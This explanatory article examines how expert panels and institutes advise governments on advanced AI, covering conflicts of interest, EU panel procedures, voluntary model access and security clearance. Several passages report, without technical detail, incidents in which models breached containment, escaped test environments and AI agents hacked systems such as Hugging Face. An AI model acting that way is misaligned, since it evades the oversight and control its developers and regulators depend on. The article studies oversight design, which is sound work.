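# Academic and expert bodies in government oversight of advanced AI: roles, conflicts of interest and safeguards

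## What universities and expert bodies do for government AI

Governments that build, buy, run or regulate advanced AI rarely employ enough people who understand it, so they turn to university researchers and expert bodies. Expert bodies are the panels, institutes, committees and university groups that give a government technical judgement on AI. These experts write scientific assessments, help check AI systems and sometimes join the civil service for a few years. Many of them also have ties to AI companies, research funders or the ministry that wants the advice. Medicine has struggled for decades to use such experts' knowledge without letting their other interests influence the result, but the problem is fairly new for AI.

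Five bodies come up repeatedly in this field:

- The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research institute inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology; the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* traces it to a government taskforce and to the Bletchley Park summit of 2023. Its staff test companies' most advanced models, several of them before release.
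- CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025 (the subject of FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*) and took its present name in autumn 2026. Its tasks, in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include voluntary agreements with developers, tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and service as industry's main contact in the US government.
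- The EU AI Act Scientific Panel consists of 60 experts, most of them academics, whom the European Commission appointed in a personal capacity for renewable terms of 24 months. They advise the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and can alert it to systemic risks.
- The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a 40-member body that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025 to assess how AI is changing the world. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa chair it together.
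- The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of research on the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI, which governments set in motion at the Bletchley Park summit. Bengio chairs that too, with advice from experts whom governments nominate.

### The state as operator and as overseer

A publicly run AI system is one that a public body builds, commissions or operates, even if a company supplied the model inside it. One example is USAi, which the US General Services Administration (GSA) runs for federal employees using models made by companies. The GSA, which does much of the federal government's central purchasing, presents USAi as a place to explore advanced models before an agency decides what to buy.

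The state is in a different position when it oversees models that companies build and sell to everyone than when it oversees its own AI, and the EU gives these two jobs to separate institutions. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the AI Office enforces the rules for providers of general-purpose models, while the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the AI that EU institutions use. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name.

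An expert's conflicts of interest depend on whether the government is overseeing a company's AI or operating a system itself. When it oversees a company, the company has the most to lose from a bad verdict, so the main concern is ties to that company, such as shares, consulting fees, a research grant or the prospect of a job. A public salary seems to protect against this kind of conflict. When the government operates the system, it is the interested party, because the ministry has spent the money, announced the launch and perhaps told parliament that the system works. A researcher who depends on that ministry's grants, or hopes for its next contract, is then in the same position as a company's consultant in the first case, and can have a serious conflict without any ties to a company. If a company supplied the model, ties to both the company and the ministry matter.

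In the United States, CAISSI tests companies' models and also has a role in the government's own use of AI. Under its earlier name, CAISI, it agreed to support the evaluation of AI for USAi. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* describes the agreement. The GSA said the partnership aims to "help agencies adopt AI faster" and more securely. An evaluator who reports a serious fault in a model on USAi slows the adoption that the GSA wants to speed up, though the partnership's aim does not imply anything improper.

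A state is also not always neutral towards the AI companies it oversees. NIST's task list for CAISI also includes securing US dominance of international standards and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. CAISI therefore has a government interest to consider even when it tests an entirely private model.

### Knowledge, oversight and staff

Experts contribute knowledge, oversight and staff, and their other interests can enter at a different point in each.

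The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* (July 2026) is a current example of experts supplying knowledge to governments. It covers seven fields, from the science of AI and its economic effects to human rights and child safety, and was released days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), Ressa says the panel was deliberately cautious and included only findings with broad scientific consensus. That makes the findings hard to dismiss, but it has a drawback, which the panel acknowledged when it warned that clear evidence may come too late to act on. Such a panel makes no decisions about any company or ministry, but a member's interests could still affect which studies it counts and how firmly it states its findings.

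Oversight brings the experts closer to particular companies. By November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel had supplied questions for the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. The Office asked the companies for every instance in which a model had breached containment, any effect on the EU, and the changes they had since made to their risk assessment and security. The wording of these questions matters because a company can answer a vague question truthfully without giving useful information, and an expert with a stake in either company would have a reason to keep the questions vague.

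Governments sometimes appoint experts to internal posts. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who works on verification (methods for proving that a system behaves as its specification requires), became Lead Scientific Adviser to the AI Office as the EU began to enforce key parts of the AI Act. According to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*, his job is to support the Office's scientific assessment of general-purpose models and its work on testing and innovation. Someone in such a post usually sees more than an outside panellist, but has more to lose by displeasing the agency.

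### What counts as a conflict of interest

The standard definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine, where ties between researchers and drug companies are widespread. A committee of the US Institute of Medicine wrote it in 2009. Under the definition in the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a person has a conflict of interest when their situation makes it possible that a secondary interest will improperly sway how they carry out a primary one.

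The primary interest is the purpose of the job. For someone who tests AI models, that purpose is to give an accurate account of what a model can do and how it fails. Secondary interests include money, career advancement, recognition, and favours to friends, students or colleagues. Most of these are legitimate and become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a professional decision. A conflict of interest is a situation that exists whether or not the person gives way to a secondary interest, so saying that an expert has one is not an accusation.

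People in that position often say that they would never let money sway them, or that others should judge their results rather than their finances. The committee rejected both replies. Outsiders can seldom establish a motive, and an inquiry thorough enough to try would be slow and intrusive. Most people who depend on an expert's decision cannot check it, and those who can may find an error only after it has done damage. Checking is especially hard for AI, since hardly anyone outside the developer can rerun a test on an unreleased model.

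The committee also distinguished two related problems. A conflict of obligation arises when two legitimate duties clash. For example, a government tester who finds a dangerous flaw in a model has a duty to the public to warn of it, but also a duty to the public to keep it secret until the developer has fixed it. A conflict of commitment concerns time and effort, as when a professor splits the week between a ministry and a university laboratory and neglects one of them.

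Codes of conduct commonly sort conflicts of interest into actual, potential and perceived. Suppose a member of an expert panel owns shares in an AI developer. The conflict is actual once the panel starts to draft questions for that developer. It is potential while the panel works on something else but might deal with the developer later. If the member sold the shares a year ago and people still wonder whether the questions are biased, the conflict is perceived.

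The National Academies committee objected to contrasting "actual" and "perceived" conflicts of interest. The contrast suggests that no real conflict exists until someone has given in to the interest, but by then it has become something worse, such as misconduct or a kickback. It also invites accusations based only on the suspicions of uninformed people. The objection is a good one, but the terms persist; the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Conflict of interest* still uses the phrase "real or perceived risk". The terms do little harm if "actual" and "potential" describe how closely an interest relates to the task, and "perceived" covers only what a reasonable and informed person would suspect.

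Conflicts also differ by the source of the secondary interest. The plainest kind is financial, as when an adviser who holds stock options in a company helps to assess that company's model. The committee thought it sensible for policies to concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate than ambition or friendship, not because it corrupts more.

An organisational conflict of interest belongs to an institution. A university that built a model for a health ministry and then wins the contract to audit it has one, even if the professor who signs the audit never worked on the model.

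A role-based conflict of interest can arise when someone holds a second post. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* mentions that Jade Leung, chief technology officer of UK AISI, became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025. Both posts are public service, and holding both probably helps the institute's findings get heard. But her role at the institute requires blunt test results, while her role as adviser serves a government that wants growth from AI, which creates a risk of conflict.

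Intellectual conflicts are the hardest to handle. The Association of Health Care Journalists counts ideological interests as conflicts, along with financial ones. In AI, the obvious example is a researcher who has spent ten years arguing that advanced systems will escape human control, or that they never could, and must now rate that risk for a government. But anyone who knows the subject has views on it, so disqualifying people for published opinions would exclude those with relevant expertise. The concern is stronger when an expert's reputation or research programme depends on one answer.

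The committee proposed six questions for judging how severe a conflict of interest is, three about the likelihood of undue influence and three about the harm that could result. The AI examples in the table are illustrations.

| Question | What it could mean for an AI expert |
|---|---|
| How valuable is the secondary interest? | Equity in a developer weighs more than a single speaking fee |
| How long and close is the relationship? | Years on a company's advisory board weigh more than one workshop |
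| How much discretion does the expert have? | Choosing the tests leaves more room for bias than running a fixed set |
| How valuable is the primary interest? | Public safety is at stake, or only the convenience of an office tool |
| How far do the consequences reach? | The verdict affects a model in worldwide use, or a pilot in one office |
| How accountable is the expert? | Independent colleagues can check the work, or nobody can |

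A small payment can still create a conflict of interest. The committee cited research in which gifts of little value influenced decisions, sometimes without the recipient realizing it.

### Why conflicts are hard to avoid in AI

Few people can assess frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day. The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI* reports the UN panel's finding that most countries lack the technical expertise to do so. As a result, the same people and institutions keep appearing. Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, also sits on the EU panel. About a sixth of the EU panel's 60 experts belong to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, and the University of Cambridge lists three current and two former members of a single research centre on the panel. The AI Office, which the panel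 advises, made Abate its own adviser, and he was still on the panel's member list when the European Commission later updated it on 5 November 2026.

Much of the expertise also comes from the companies. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) names Paul Christiano, who earlier led work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended, as the US centre's head of AI safety. A rule against any past or present company tie would exclude people like him. The National Academies committee did not ask for such a rule, and allowed a conflict to continue where the expected benefits, together with safeguards, outweigh the risk.

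Unsettled methods leave more room for improper influence because they give the expert more discretion. The committee saw less room for it in medical research that follows standard methods, but AI has few such methods. Sayash Kapoor, who researches the evaluation of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps on their own), points out in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that no standard process exists for testing how safely agents act in the real world. A tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made while booking, so whoever decides what to check has considerable influence over whether the agent passes.

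Companies hold most of what an evaluator needs, including the models. UK AISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements. In October 2026 the British AI minister confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A month earlier the institute had written that Anthropic was giving no organisation outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model, and press reports said the White House was asking OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers. An institute that can lose its access has a reason to stay on good terms with those who grant it, even if nobody makes a threat.

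Computing power is just as concentrated. In 2025, the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%, according to the UN panel's figures in The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*. US institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. These figures are by country, and the clusters include both public and private machines, so they do not measure how much companies hold compared with universities. The panel was less exact about that comparison, saying that companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, The National reported.

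Public funding is small compared with what companies can offer. CAISSI has $10 million a year, AP reported. UK AISI is the best-funded body of its kind, with about £66 million a year according to *AI oversight*, an opinion column in Mint. The autumn 2026 budget gives it another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The same budget set aside £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab. AI firms including OpenAI and Anthropic are adding £200 million in credits to spend on their own models, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*, though *Budget Bytes*, from the trade body techUK, says "up to" £200 million. The companies' offer could therefore be worth twice the public money for the lab and about three times UK AISI's yearly budget. If the lab has to tell ministers whether one of those models helps people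 make biological weapons, it will be judging a supplier that its own research depends on.

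## Deciding what an expert body may do and see

A government that sets up an expert body must decide what the experts may demand, who must answer them and what happens after they report. The possible powers, from weakest to strongest, are advising on request, publishing on the experts' own initiative, obtaining information, testing a system, triggering a formal decision and blocking deployment. A body can hold a strong power without holding every weaker one. UK AISI tests models but cannot compel a company to hand one over, while the EU panel can make the AI Office take a formal decision about a model that no panel member has tested.

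### From advice to a veto

A body that only answers the government's questions is cheap to set up, and officials tend to speak to it openly because it doesn't threaten them. It also leaves every decision with people whom voters or parliament can hold to account. But the government picks the questions, so a ministry that suspects that its benefits system misjudges disabled applicants can avoid the problem by asking the experts about running costs.

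Experts who may publish on their own initiative can raise awkward subjects without being asked. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, works either on request or on its own initiative, according to the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. But officials may share less with a group that could criticise them in public, and without their help the group has little information beyond what companies and ministries have already disclosed.

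A right to information lets experts read a developer's internal test results, incident logs and security plans. Companies object that these documents contain trade secrets, and a description of an unfixed weakness would be dangerous if it reached an attacker. The documents also cover only what the developer thought to check, so a company that never tested whether its agent could escape from a sealed test environment has no results to hand over.

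Testing lets experts look for faults that the developer missed or preferred not to find. It is expensive because it takes permanent staff, computing power and secure premises. Tests of an unreleased model also have to fit into the weeks before a launch date that the company sets. The testers' choices, such as which tools to give the model and how long to let it work, can greatly change the result. A company may also present a clean result as an endorsement of things nobody tested.

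If an expert body can trigger a formal decision, it is harder for a government to quietly shelve the body's warnings. An authority that courts and parliaments can check must then decide how to respond. That authority can still choose to do nothing, however, and after a few false alarms, people may not take the experts' next warning seriously.

An expert body with the power to block deployment can stop a launch even when the government wants it. Ministers who have already announced a date have a strong incentive to discount a warning, but they could not ignore a veto. The main argument against a veto is that stopping a useful system also harms people, and weighing one harm against the other is a political judgement that nobody elected the experts to make. A body with a veto would also need hearings, lawyers and an appeal procedure, which would make it a regulator. None of the five bodies that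 come up repeatedly in this field has a veto.

Conflict-of-interest rules should get stricter as an expert body's powers grow. The National Academies committee asked how much discretion an expert has and how far the consequences of a decision reach, and stronger powers increase both. A member who only summarises research might keep a few shares in a developer and declare them, but one who can stop that developer's launch should hold none.

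A right to information and a power to trigger a decision are probably the best fit for academics who meet a few times a year, because testing requires permanent staff and a veto requires a legal department. The EU gave its panel roughly that combination, with conditions on both powers.

### How the EU panel obtains information

Article 68 of the AI Act lists the panel's tasks, which include issuing alerts, helping to develop evaluation methods and advising on how to classify models (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 68*). The panel also supports national market surveillance authorities, which enforce the rules for most other AI systems, when they ask for help. Members may not seek or take instructions from anyone while doing this work.

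The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the panel's procedures. Members can start work on their own initiative, but the Commission pays them only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so an expert who investigates a risk the Office has not asked about does so unpaid. The AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre jointly run the panel's secretariat, which must publish the panel's opinions without undue delay unless publication would disclose confidential business information, trade secrets or "strategic interests of the Union". The regulation does not define those interests, so an official could perhaps cite them to withhold an opinion that embarrasses a European AI project.

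If the panel wants information that a company has not published, it has to go through the AI Office:

1. The Commission, in consultation with the panel's chair, appoints a rapporteur (the member who leads a task) and two contributors.
2. At least a third of the members, 20 of 60, authorise the rapporteur to make a request.
3. The rapporteur shows the AI Office that the task is impossible without the information, and that the request covers no more than the task needs.
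4. The AI Office decides within two weeks whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking account of trade secrets and confidential business information. If it refuses, it gives the panel its reasons.
5. If it agrees, it may prepare a decision for the Commission, which then sends the provider a request under Article 91 of the AI Act.
6. Before seeing the reply, the rapporteur signs a declaration to use it only for the stated purpose and describes how the group will keep it safe. The AI Office can still refuse access if it foresees a risk to security or confidentiality.

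The Commission and its AI Office can therefore stop the panel by not appointing a rapporteur, turning down the request, or withholding the answer.

There is a reasonable case for the second of these controls. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a request under Article 91 binds the provider and must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company can challenge the request in court, where the Commission would have to defend it, so it would be odd to let 20 part-time experts issue one alone. But the AI Office could also refuse to issue a request because it is short of staff or in the middle of a delicate negotiation with the same company. The regulation partly guards against this by requiring the AI Office to report regularly on requests and decisions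 to the AI Board, where the member states sit.

Only the rapporteur and the two contributors can see the answer, so at least 17 of the 20 members who supported the request will never read it. Access lasts for a limited time, though those three can ask for an extension.

According to the European Commission, all members must not disclose confidential information they acquire through the panel, and each has signed a declaration of confidentiality. They must also follow Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which imposes professional secrecy on people who serve EU institutions, and the Commission's rules on classified and sensitive unclassified information. A member who breaches these duties risks dismissal from the panel.

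In its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024), the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, asked the Commission to delete the references to trade and business secrets from the Commission's *Draft implementing regulation* (2024). It argued that the panel should get whatever information it needs, because the law already binds members to professional secrecy.

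The Commission kept the references, which appear in the final regulation in recital 12, Article 15 on making requests and Article 16 on deciding them. ICCL had more success with its demand for a deadline, which became the two-week limit. The limit is not strict, because the AI Office can ask for more information at any time before it decides, and the request then counts as incomplete until the rapporteur supplies it. ICCL also wanted the Commission to publish each decision to grant or refuse a request, with the reasons. Under the final text, the panel receives the reasons and the AI Board receives regular reports, but publication is not required.

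ICCL's objection to the trade-secret test still looks sound. Only three people can read the material, under a signed undertaking and for a limited time. A further test before the request goes out therefore adds little protection and gives the AI Office another ground for refusal. A company would answer that a signature does not prevent a leak, and that losing a seat on a part-time panel is a mild penalty for exposing the design of a valuable model. That is a better argument for tight security and heavier penalties than for keeping the information from the panel altogether.

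### How the EU panel raises an alert

A qualified alert is the panel's formal warning to the AI Office about a general-purpose model, and the panel can prepare one without anyone's permission. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) gives the two grounds in Article 90 of the AI Act. Either the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or the model meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). The Commission can also place a model in the class by decision, based on criteria such as its size and number of users.

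An alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members, which is 31 of 60. The regulation counts all members, so abstaining or missing the meeting has the same effect as voting no on an ordinary vote. The panel's rules of procedure may reduce this effect because they must include a silence procedure, in which a proposal passes unless members object. The alert must give the provider's contact details, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. Members send it through a secure interface and can later correct or withdraw it.

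The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide whether to act. It can have the Commission request documents under Article 91, evaluate the model under Article 92 or ask the provider for measures under Article 93, up to withdrawing the model from the market. An alert can also lead the Commission to designate the model as having systemic risk, which requires the provider to assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against intruders. Before launching a measure, the AI Office informs the AI Board. A rapporteur and two contributors from the panel advise on what follows. If the AI Office decides against any measure, it closes the alert.

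The regulation does not oblige the AI Office to explain why it closed an alert. This is strange, because the office must give reasons when it refuses a request for information. So a majority of the panel could warn that a model is dangerous and get less explanation than a rapporteur whose request for a test report was refused.

The confidentiality rules can also force most members to vote on an alert without seeing the best evidence for it. Suppose that evidence is in documents that a provider supplied under Article 91, and only three members have read them. An alert needs 31 votes, so at least 28 must come from members who haven't seen the documents. Those members can rely on the three readers' judgement or on what is already public. If they rely on the readers, the alert depends heavily on three people whom the Commission chose, and any conflict of interest among them matters more than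 it otherwise would. The rapporteur could reduce the problem by showing all members a summary without the company's secrets, but the regulation has no procedure for that.

The Commission also controls testing, and the panel as a whole cannot order a test. The Commission can appoint individual panel members to carry out an Article 92 evaluation on its behalf, but it must first consider whether the appointment would compromise their current work for the panel. If it would, another member takes over their panel work. The Commission has also drafted more detailed rules for these evaluations. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, the draft covers how to select independent experts and would require the Commission to specify the technical means and conditions of access whenever it demands access to a model.

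### What the EU panel has done so far

The European Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to its announcement, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The AI Office's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August, and the Office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August, as Mondaq reports. Some requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

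Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, called a special meeting of the panel on 9 October. The Commission lists three subjects for the meeting: incidents in which developers lost control of models, how well people can monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, Virkkunen cited incidents in her speech at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and some independent organisations that evaluate models.

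The panel then contributed its questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission describes these as the AI Office's own requests, so the panel seems to have advised on them rather than using its own procedure, in which a rapporteur is backed by 20 members. The case therefore does not show whether the AI Office would make a request at the panel's urging if it did not already want to.

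The requests also raised the question of how far the AI Act reaches. Some lawyers hold that it covers only models already on the market, and several of the incidents happened during tests. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the rules do not apply while a model is in testing, but do apply once it gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave the example of the attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. If the Commission is right, it can investigate such an escape after it has happened, but cannot demand to see a model that stays in its test environment.

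On 18 November the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, told the AI Board about the panel's work, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). Five days later, almost a quarter of the way through their 24-month term, the members met in person for the first time, at their second regular meeting. In the morning the AI Office briefed them on its first enforcement actions and asked them to propose topics. They were still deciding what to do first, and in the afternoon they discussed the scope of their initial work on five subjects, the European Commission reported: evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and social risks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

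No qualified alert is on the public record. The Commission's accounts of these meetings do not mention one, although the autumn's incidents were the kind that might prompt one. The panel may have issued an alert that was not published, since the regulation's list of documents for publication includes opinions and recommendations but not alerts. It may also have seen no need for one, because the AI Office was already investigating the companies concerned.

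### Access by agreement

UK AISI has no power like the one in Article 91. Developers let it test their models voluntarily, which has advantages. The institute often gets a model before release, when the developer can still fix what it finds, whereas the Commission's official ruled out applying the AI Act during testing. Engineers may also explain more to testers they trust than to an authority that can fine them. In a September 2026 letter to a parliamentary committee, quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, credited "trusted relationships" with letting it test models that represent jumps in ability across the industry. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

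The same letter acknowledged that the institute had no access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. A possible political reason emerged on 24 September, when Reuters' *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until a US review. Mint reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models, and described this as existing policy for "every new frontier model".

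Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for testing. It is still unclear whether the request explains the Mythos 5.1 case. Mint wrote that Anthropic appeared to have followed the request, while Bloomberg had earlier reported that the company gave the institute no explanation.

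On 11 October, Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* reported, citing the Telegraph, that American developers could again give the institute early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed the reversal on 12 October, saying in a speech that the UK had worked with the US government to retain access before release. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he replied that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

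The public block, which lasted 17 days from Politico's report, is the clearest evidence so far of how access by agreement can fail. Neither company had quarrelled with the institute, and no report describes a formal legal order. A request from the government of the country where both companies are based was apparently enough to block access. The institute had nothing to appeal against, since nobody had broken a rule.

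CAISI also relies on agreements. Its predecessor signed the first ones with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reported that they gave the US institute access before and after release but were not legally binding. At the time, the institute planned to work with its British counterpart on feedback to the two companies. An American tester is still in a safer position than a British one, because its own government is the one most able to influence these companies.

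A British law modelled on Article 91 would have helped only in part. It could have obliged the companies to answer questions about models on sale in the UK, but it would have been harder to apply to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to organisations in the United States. A binding British demand could also have left a company with contradictory instructions from two governments, and the company might then have kept its model out of the UK, the smaller market. The EU has a larger market to bargain with, but it has not yet had to enforce a demand that Washington opposed.

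Statutory powers and voluntary contact can coexist. In July 2026, days before the AI Office's powers began, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their hacking incidents before the public knew of them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. One official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up more formally. Companies probably talk more readily when they know a binding request may follow. A sensible design would therefore use agreements for early testing and reserve legal powers for serious incidents and for companies that refuse.

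### Systems that the state runs itself

These powers mostly concern companies and only partly cover publicly run AI systems. The AI Act's definition of a provider includes public authorities and agencies, so a welfare agency with its own fraud-detection system can be a provider, just as a company can.

The panel's alerts and information requests, however, apply to general-purpose models. If the agency built its system on a company's model, the panel could seek documents about the model from the company, but it could not use that procedure to get the agency's records of people whom the system wrongly accused. The panel can help examine such a system if a national market surveillance authority asks the AI Office for the panel's support. The authority must justify its request, and the AI Office decides within two weeks, considering how much work the panel can take on and whether all member states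 get fair access to it. If the AI Office agrees, the Commission appoints a rapporteur and two contributors.

This route works only if one part of the state wants help investigating another. A national authority that answers to the same ministers as the welfare agency may prefer not to ask for help, and the panel cannot require it to ask.

The AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The panel therefore has no power over an army's targeting system or an intelligence agency's surveillance tool, even though mistakes in either could kill people. If an army uses a general-purpose model that a company also sells to the public, the model stays within the Act. The panel could warn the AI Office about a flaw in that model while knowing nothing about how the army uses it.

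British and American testers face a similar limit. UK AISI's agreements with developers give it no right to inspect a ministry's system. In his October speech, Narayan said he would work with other ministries to evaluate what AI can do and to find weaknesses in government systems before attackers exploit them. He said two pilots with frontier AI had already identified more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. This security work is useful, but it depends on the ministries' cooperation and covers ways to break into government computers, not unfair decisions by government AI. CAISI's evaluations for USAi also depend on an agreement with the agency that runs the platform.

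A government that wants independent experts to check its own AI has to grant them access itself, preferably before the system exists, because the responsible ministry will have less reason to agree once it has a faulty system to defend. The project's founding decision can allow the experts to read the test records, try the system before launch and after each major update, and send their findings to someone outside the ministry, such as a parliamentary committee or the national auditor.

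### How security clearance narrows the choice

Access to a sensitive system often requires security clearance, an official finding that a person can be trusted with classified information. The EU panel's rules require the Commission to consider "security concerns", along with expertise, availability and possible conflicts of interest, when it assigns members to a task. Members must also follow the Commission's rules on classified information, so even a well-qualified member cannot work on a document that those rules bar them from seeing.

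Requiring security clearance narrows the pool of experts. For the higher grades of secrecy, governments usually vet their own citizens and look closely at foreign ties, and AI researchers often study in one country, work in another and write papers with colleagues in a third. On the Commission's list, 11 of the panel's 60 members are nationals of countries outside the EU and the European Economic Area, including Canada, the United States, China and the United Kingdom. The Commission chose them partly to bring in perspectives from elsewhere, and they are probably the hardest to clear for European secrets. Vetting also takes time, which matters when a ministry wants an answer before a launch.

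Academics have a further reason to stay away because their careers depend on publishing, and someone who spends a year on classified tests may have nothing to show a hiring committee. People who already hold clearance have often worked for a defence ministry, an intelligence service or one of their contractors. They may be excellent, but a panel made up only of them will have close ties to the institutions whose systems it examines.

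If a defence ministry runs an AI system and the same government decides who gets clearance, the government can exclude a critic without giving a reason that outsiders can check. An expert whose other work depends on clearance also has reason to be cautious in a report, because losing clearance could end that work too. UK AISI depends on developers for access in a similar way, but here the government can withdraw it.

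Some of these effects are avoidable. A government can start vetting a mixed group of experts when it sets up the body, so that it has people to choose from when an urgent case arises. Experts without clearance can design the tests and decide in advance what would count as a failure. Cleared colleagues can then run the tests and report the results in a form the whole group may read. If experts could appeal to someone outside the ministry, officials would find it harder to avoid criticism by refusing clearance. Officials can also classify only the parts of a system that need to be secret. An enemy could exploit the location of a sensor, but at least a parliamentary committee should be able to see how often a system mistakes civilians for soldiers.

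## Commissioning a scientific assessment

Few ministers have time to read the research on AI, so governments ask experts to summarise it in a written assessment. The experts judge which published studies to trust, what those studies show together and where evidence is lacking, usually without running tests of their own. Whoever commissions the assessment has to decide who sets the questions, who writes, who reviews the drafts, what happens when the writers disagree and who approves the final text.

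The International AI Safety Report, whose latest edition came out in February 2026, and the UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026 followed different procedures on these matters. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses a third. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (United Nations University, 2025) notes that people have often compared the UN panel with the IPCC.

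| Step | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | The chair settles the scope | The General Assembly sets the limits and the members choose the themes | Governments help to define them |
| Writers | The chair picks them | The 40 members write the report themselves | A bureau that governments elect picks authors from nominations |
| Review | Advisers whom governments nominate, and outside reviewers | Members read one another's drafts | Outside experts and governments |
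| Disagreement | The chair and writers decide how to present it | Members negotiate a wording | Authors judge the evidence, and governments negotiate the summary |
| Approval | The chair and writers | The panel, by "broad consensus" | Governments, line by line for the summary |

### Questions and writers

Letting the chair set the scope and choose the writers, as in the Safety Report, is probably the fastest arrangement, and readers know who is responsible if a topic is missing. But a chair with strong views can unintentionally bias a report by choosing writers who see the field the same way. Advisers nominated by governments are a partial check, because they can get a sentence corrected but will find it harder to add a subject that nobody has been asked to write about.

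The General Assembly confined the UN panel to non-military uses of AI, so the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) leaves out autonomous weapons. Within that limit, the members chose seven themes together, with one working group for each. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), Bengio told the General Assembly on 19 June that members ranked the groups and joined the ones where they thought they could contribute most. He said a volunteer in each group kept it on schedule but had no extra say over the text.

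Letting experts choose their own group puts them where they know most. But a group may then fill up with people who already think its subject is important, and outsiders cannot tell whether any member doubted its importance.

Governments have much more influence over the IPCC. They help to define its questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries, while experts assess the evidence and write the reports, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Its author, Tony Oweke, represented 134 developing countries in the UN's negotiations on AI. He recalls that those countries wanted a modest channel for governments to guide the AI panel and that richer countries fiercely opposed it. The resulting resolution was vague and did not specify how the panel should make its rules of procedure. A plenary of all member states decides the IPCC's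 rules.

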